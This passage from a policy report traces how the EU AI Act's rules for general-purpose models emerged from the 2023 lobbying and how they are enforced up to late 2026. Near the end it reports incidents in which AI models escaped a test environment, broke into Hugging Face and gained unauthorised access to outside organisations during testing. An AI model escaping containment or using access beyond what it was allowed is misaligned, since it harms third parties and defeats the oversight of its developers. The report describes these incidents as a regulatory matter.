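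Wachter wanted audits to go beyond red-teaming through a model's public interface, which she compared to questioning the doorman of a building one is not allowed to enter. The German AI Association feared that disclosure duties could expose trade secrets. Hacker took that risk seriously but still wanted vetted independent researchers to have access, as they do to very large platforms under the Digital Services Act.

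### All models or only the strongest

Opponents of the exemption disagreed on which models the law should cover. AI4People backed the Parliament's rules for every foundation model, and BEUC had earlier backed them for generative AI. Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (28 November 2023) proposes two levels of obligations. All developers would have to disclose how they trained their models, what data they used and what resources the training consumed. Heavier duties would apply only to models deployed at scale by organisations with the means to comply.

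Open Future, a think tank that supports open-source development, proposed this scheme because independent developers could not have met all the requirements of Article 28b. Documentation was easier for them because well-run open-source projects already produce it. Open Future had published the idea in July with Creative Commons, Hugging Face, GitHub and others, and found key elements of it in Spain's mid-November plan.

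Daniel Privitera, head of the KIRA Center, a German organisation concerned with AI risks, gave an interview to Table.Media on 24 November under the headline "We should limit strict rules to the strongest AI models". In it, he also warned against letting American developers write their own rules. KIRA states its aim in the German lobby register as binding transparency and evaluation duties for providers of general-purpose AI.

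Open Future and Privitera would both accept a tiered law, but they differed on which models should face the stricter duties. Open Future's test was based on how widely a model was used and who operated it, while Privitera's was based on how capable it was. A very capable model released for free by a small laboratory might be exempt from the stricter duties under Open Future's test but subject to them under Privitera's.

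Hacker considered the lower tier in Spain's plan too weak. He thought models well below GPT-4 could also help people write malware or prepare attacks with biological weapons, so every developer, including those who publish open-source models, should have duties on cybersecurity and risk reduction. He also thought Spain's threshold of 10^26 operations would probably miss GPT-4, and preferred 10^24. This is a serious objection to having strict rules only for the top tier, because a threshold set for future models leaves those already in use with little more than paperwork.

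Parts of the industry were closer to Open Future's position than the tone of the debate that month suggests. DIGITALEUROPE supported limiting the rules on foundation models to transparency standards. Like the German AI Association, it was mainly concerned with what developers tell their business customers, while Open Future also wanted researchers, regulators and civil society to have this information.

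### ControlAI's poll

ControlAI, a group campaigning against the exemption, tried to show that voters were on its side. ControlAI's *Polling Shows Europeans Want Legal Requirements for AI Development* (2023) presents an online survey that YouGov carried out from 21 to 28 November. The national samples, weighted to represent all adults, comprised 1,095 people in France, 1,136 in Germany, 1,052 in Italy and 1,110 in Spain. According to ControlAI:

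- more than 80 percent in each country thought the Act should hold the creators of models wholly or partly responsible for harm, and no more than 6 percent would hold only the distributors responsible;
- more than two thirds wanted creators to have to prove that their models are safe, with 78 percent in Spain;
- between 63 percent (France) and 68 percent (Germany) wanted governments to make companies register training runs for powerful models;
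- more than 60 percent did not trust the heads of technology companies to act in the public interest on AI.

ControlAI paraphrases the questions without giving their wording, which matters in a poll by a campaign group. The first result also combines two answers, and "partly responsible" fits nearly every position in the dispute, but Davies reported it for Euronews as support for making developers liable "instead of" the smaller firms that distribute or use the models. Respondents went further than Article 28b on proof of safety. None of the reported results compares a binding law with a code of conduct, which was the choice the governments faced.

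The general direction is still credible. In its own monthly survey in 2025, YouGov asked people in seven EU countries whether it was more important to regulate AI effectively or to encourage its development. Majorities of 55 to 73 percent chose regulation.

### The campaign's effect on the outcome

The exemption failed in December, but the dates make it hard to credit ControlAI or any of the other groups with defeating it. Agence Europe reported at the time that the Parliament had opposed it from the start. The Commission's compromise was ready two days before the authors' letter to Scholz, and Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge, had publicly criticised Mistral's lobbying before AI4People wrote to the three leaders.

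Outside experts may have had more influence earlier in the year. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute and other researchers argued, with more than 50 signatories, that the Act must not exempt general-purpose AI. Two months later the Parliament adopted Article 28b.

In late November the Council was the institution that had to change its position, and on the 28th Spain circulated a draft with binding duties. The scientists' letter and Open Future's article came out that same day, and fieldwork for ControlAI's poll ended then too, so none of the three can have shaped the draft. On 7 December, Hacker thought the emerging deal was probably based on this Spanish draft.

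The campaigners could still have influenced whether Paris, Berlin and Rome accepted it. The outcome was uncertain. On 27 November, Fortune (2023) had called the Commission's compromise "weak sauce" by the Parliament's standards and said a delay into 2024 was quite likely. Berlin in particular had heard from authors, prominent scientists and its own data protection authorities within nine days, which may have made blocking the law more embarrassing. The timing allows for such an effect but does not establish it. In its register entry, KIRA records what it asked for and notes that the December draft contained such duties, but does not claim to have brought them about.

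## How the final rules compare with the demands

The last trilogue began at 3 pm on Wednesday 6 December 2023 and ended shortly before midnight on Friday, after more than 37 hours of talks. Agence Europe reported that the negotiators settled foundation models in the first 22 hours and that the Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed. On Friday they turned to banned practices and national security, where the Council had the advantage. The Parliament therefore prevailed on foundation models, which EDRi and Access Now had left out of their joint letters, but made concessions on the police powers that those letters were about.

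The civil society groups did not fully prevail, even on foundation models. The final AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), is much closer to the draft that Spain circulated on 28 November than to the Parliament's Article 28b. Its duties for providers of general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025.

### Duties for every model and for the strongest

The European Commission's *Article 53*, from its online edition of the Act as it stood in July 2026, contains the basic duties. Every provider of a general-purpose model must:

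- write technical documentation, including the results of its evaluations, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including rightsholders' opt-outs from text and data mining;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, using a template from the AI Office.

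The documentation specified in Annex XI covers the model's architecture and number of parameters, where the training data came from and how the provider selected them, the steps taken to detect bias, the computing power used, and known or estimated energy consumption. Annex XII is a shorter list of information for downstream companies. Much of this resembles the model card that France, Germany and Italy had proposed, but the Commission can now fine a provider that gives it false or incomplete information.

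Open-source providers are exempt from the first two duties if their licence lets anyone use, change and pass on the model, and they publish its weights and architecture. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary. The exemption is an odd fit with Open Future's 2023 argument that well-run open-source projects could manage documentation more easily than any other part of Article 28b.

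The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act ties to the capabilities of the most advanced models and to large-scale effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Under Article 55, providers of such models must also test them with state-of-the-art methods, including simulated attacks. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the hardware they run on. Spain's November draft would have made every provider evaluate its models, whereas the final law requires this only for models with systemic risk. The final law also dropped Article 28b's duties to control the quality of training data and to register every foundation model.

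Article 101 of the AI Act lets the European Commission fine any general-purpose model provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, so the basic duties carry penalties too. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Which models cross the line

A model belongs to the stricter class if it has "high-impact capabilities". The European Commission's *Article 51* contains a presumption that it does when its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. For a standard language model, a common estimate is:

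operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments in the training text. The factor of 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and another four to work out how to adjust the model. Two models trained on 15 trillion tokens fall on different sides of the line:

- 70 billion parameters: 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24, below the threshold;
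- 400 billion parameters: 6 × (400 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^25, above it.

With that much text, a model crosses the 10^25 threshold at about 111 billion parameters. Spain's draft threshold of 10^26 would have left both models in the lower class, while the 10^24 that Philipp Hacker preferred would have put both in the upper one. The negotiators moved from Spain's figure towards Hacker's but stopped at 10^25. At the time, the change mattered mainly for GPT-4. Kris Shrishak pointed out that it was the only model then known to exceed 10^25, since Google had not disclosed a figure for Gemini, according to the European AI Fund's *European Civil Society on the AI Act deal*.

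A provider can challenge the presumption by trying to show that its model's capabilities do not present a systemic risk despite the computing power used, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Providers must report their own models within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that they will meet it, as Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* sets out.

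The Commission can also place a model that falls below the threshold in the stricter class, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider, including the size and quality of the training data, test results, the model's autonomy and access to tools, and the number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market. In Spain's draft that number would have been enough to put a model in the systemic-risk class, but in the Act it is one criterion among several.

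### The demands against the text

The table compares the main demands with the Act. "Partly met" ranges from a duty that applies to fewer models than the groups wanted to one that barely addresses their complaint.

| Demand | Who made it | Rule in the Act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding duties | The July 2023 coalition, including EDRi and Access Now; Netzwerk Autorenrechte; AI4People; Open Future | Articles 53 and 55 place duties on model providers | Met |
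| Sanctions | Netzwerk Autorenrechte; AlgorithmWatch | Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Met |
| Coverage of all models | BEUC, for generative AI; AI4People, for foundation models | Basic duties for all, with an open-source exemption; risk duties only for systemic-risk models | Partly met |
| Independent audit | AlgorithmWatch; Future of Life Institute, for external testing | No duty to commission an audit; the AI Office may evaluate a model under Article 92 | Refused |
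| Public transparency on training data | Open Future | Public summary; fuller documentation goes to authorities on request | Partly met |
| Energy data | Open Future; AlgorithmWatch | Consumption figures in the documentation for authorities, with no duty to publish them | Partly met |
| Copyright | Netzwerk Autorenrechte | Policy for respecting opt-outs, plus the public summary | Partly met |
| Help for downstream firms | The July 2023 coalition; the scientists who wrote to Berlin | Information under Article 53 and Annex XII | Partly met |
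| Criteria based on social impact | AlgorithmWatch | Computing threshold, with capabilities and reach as further criteria | Partly met |
| A role for civil society | AlgorithmWatch | Groups may support the drafting of codes of practice under Article 56 | Partly met |

The final Act does not require independent audits, but Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model when the provider's documents are insufficient or when it is investigating systemic risks. The Office can appoint independent experts and demand access to the source code, which goes well beyond the tests through a public interface that Sandra Wachter criticised. But the Office decides whether to use this power, so a provider can release a powerful model that no outsider has examined. The Future of Life Institute's demand for compulsory external testing would have prevented this.

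Under the final Act, authors can read a summary of the training content and check whether a developer has a policy on opt-outs. They would have lost both under the three governments' plan. The summary need not list individual works, so a novelist may still be unable to tell whether a developer used a particular book. The Act also does not require consent in advance, and the lack of such consent was the authors' original complaint.

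The Act gives companies that build on a model more information about it, but leaves most of the contract terms to them and the provider. AlgorithmWatch had wanted regulators to examine the terms that providers impose. Companies that build on a model covered by the open-source exemption have no right to the Annex XII information, though they can inspect the model's published weights.

AlgorithmWatch's demand on social impact was the least fully met of the demands that partly succeeded. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights and society, so providers of models in the systemic-risk class have to consider such harm. But the criteria for that class still mainly measure capability and reach, so a modest model that a welfare office uses badly could hurt many people without qualifying.

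### How the groups judged the deal

On 9 December, BEUC objected that the models behind systems such as ChatGPT would face no compulsory independent third-party audit and too little transparency for public scrutiny. It also criticised "an over-reliance on companies' goodwill to self-regulate" across the Act. The complaint about audits was accurate and still applies. The complaint about goodwill is less convincing for general-purpose models, because providers face fines if they ignore their duties, but it has some merit where a provider assesses its own risks and no authority checks the result.

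AlgorithmWatch was more positive about this part of the deal. In *AI Act deal*, the group's executive director, Matthias Spielkamp, welcomed that large systems were "not merely left to self-regulation" and that developers would have to disclose their energy use. He regretted that the deal did not protect click workers, who label and sort training data, or give stronger rights to those affected. He also warned that politicians might present the rules as a compromise when they were "rather minimal". He was too optimistic about energy disclosure, since under the final text the figures go to the authorities rather than the public.

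Neither EDRi nor Access Now mentioned foundation models in its assessment. EDRi called the agreement "mostly a shell of the AI law Europe really needs" because of its exceptions for facial recognition, predictive policing and emotion recognition. Access Now's *Human rights protections…with exceptions* focuses on the same subjects and the Article 6 filter. It also criticises the whole risk-based approach for limiting protection to a few uses. BEUC had used much the same reasoning in October to argue for rules on chatbots, but Access Now did not apply it to foundation models.

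The groups made these judgements about a political agreement, before the negotiators had published a legal text. This explains some of the differences between what the groups expected and what the law contains.

### The code of practice

France, Germany and Italy got a code of practice, but under Article 56 of the Act it helps providers show that they meet their legal duties rather than replacing those duties. A provider that does not follow the code must convince the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way. activeMind.legal's *Article 55* confirms this for systemic-risk models. A company therefore cannot escape its obligations by leaving the code, a danger campaigners had illustrated with X's departure from the disinformation code.

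Signing a code of practice gives a provider less protection than it would have under Spain's November draft, because a provider is now presumed to comply only if it meets a formal European standard. But the Commission must consider a provider's commitments under a code when it sets a fine.

The code still matters a great deal because the Act leaves much open. Article 55 does not say how often a provider should test a model or when a risk is too high. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) describes the code as a way to help companies comply while external bodies develop technical standards. Until those standards exist, the people who write the code decide much of what the duties mean in practice.

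AlgorithmWatch had foreseen this when it asked for a wider drafting forum in November 2023. Article 56 allows civil society organisations, academics and downstream providers to "support the process". Independent experts led the drafting from autumn 2024, with nearly 1,000 participants. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained in 2025 that the large model developers had separate workshops with the drafters while most other participants had far less access. Reporters Without Borders left the process in early 2025 because it thought the drafts neglected the threat to reliable information.

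The Commission published the finished code on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last meant only for providers of systemic-risk models. Signatories to that chapter undertake to have independent outside experts evaluate their models, which partly meets the demand for audits that the Act did not meet. Exceptions apply, for example when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when the provider cannot find a suitable evaluator.

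OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon were among the signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in August 2025. So were Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the two start-ups whose interests had featured heavily in the case for self-regulation. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. By the summer of 2026, "most of the relevant providers" of the most advanced models had signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Campaigners had worried in 2023 about a company refusing to sign a voluntary code, as Meta did, but Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act bind Meta anyway.

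### The Digital Omnibus

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a simplification law known as the Digital Omnibus. That law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), leaves Articles 51 to 55 unchanged, so the two levels of duty and the 10^25 threshold remain. It changes one paragraph of Article 56, so that the Commission can no longer approve a code of practice through a formal legal act and instead publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. According to the preamble, this is because such codes have "limited legal effect". The change moves the code even further from the central role the three governments wanted for it.

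The Omnibus also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The outcome is nearly the reverse of what the non-paper proposed, because the Commission can already enforce the rules on models, while the main duties for companies that use AI for hiring or credit scoring have not yet begun. This sequence helps downstream firms, which should receive documentation from model providers well before their own duties begin.

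### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over model providers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties. The Commission can demand information and access to a model, require a provider to reduce a risk, impose fines, and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market. It says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with providers. These may solve problems faster than a formal case, but outsiders have little way of judging whether the Commission is being too lenient.

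Some of the new arrangements correspond to campaigners' demands. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announces a channel for downstream companies to report model providers and a secure channel for whistleblowers. The public complaint tool covers providers of AI systems that the AI Office supervises. A panel of 60 independent experts can warn the AI Office about systemic risks. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists Yoshua Bengio, who signed the scientists' 2023 letter to the German government, as a member. A separate advisory forum includes civil society.

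Staffing may limit what the AI Office can do with these powers. In June 2026, 40 of its 140 staff members worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). That is a small team for supervising all the leading developers, even with help from outside experts.

The first serious test of the rules concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that one of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen,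 the commissioner responsible, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December, it had not announced formal proceedings against either company.

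A case would depend partly on how far the Act covers work inside a laboratory. The Act exempts research and testing before a model's release, and some lawyers argue that this puts both incidents beyond the Commission's powers. But Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the law has a gap that hardly anyone raised in November 2023, when both sides were arguing about models already available to customers. The non-paper would have given the Commission little more than a model card to work with.
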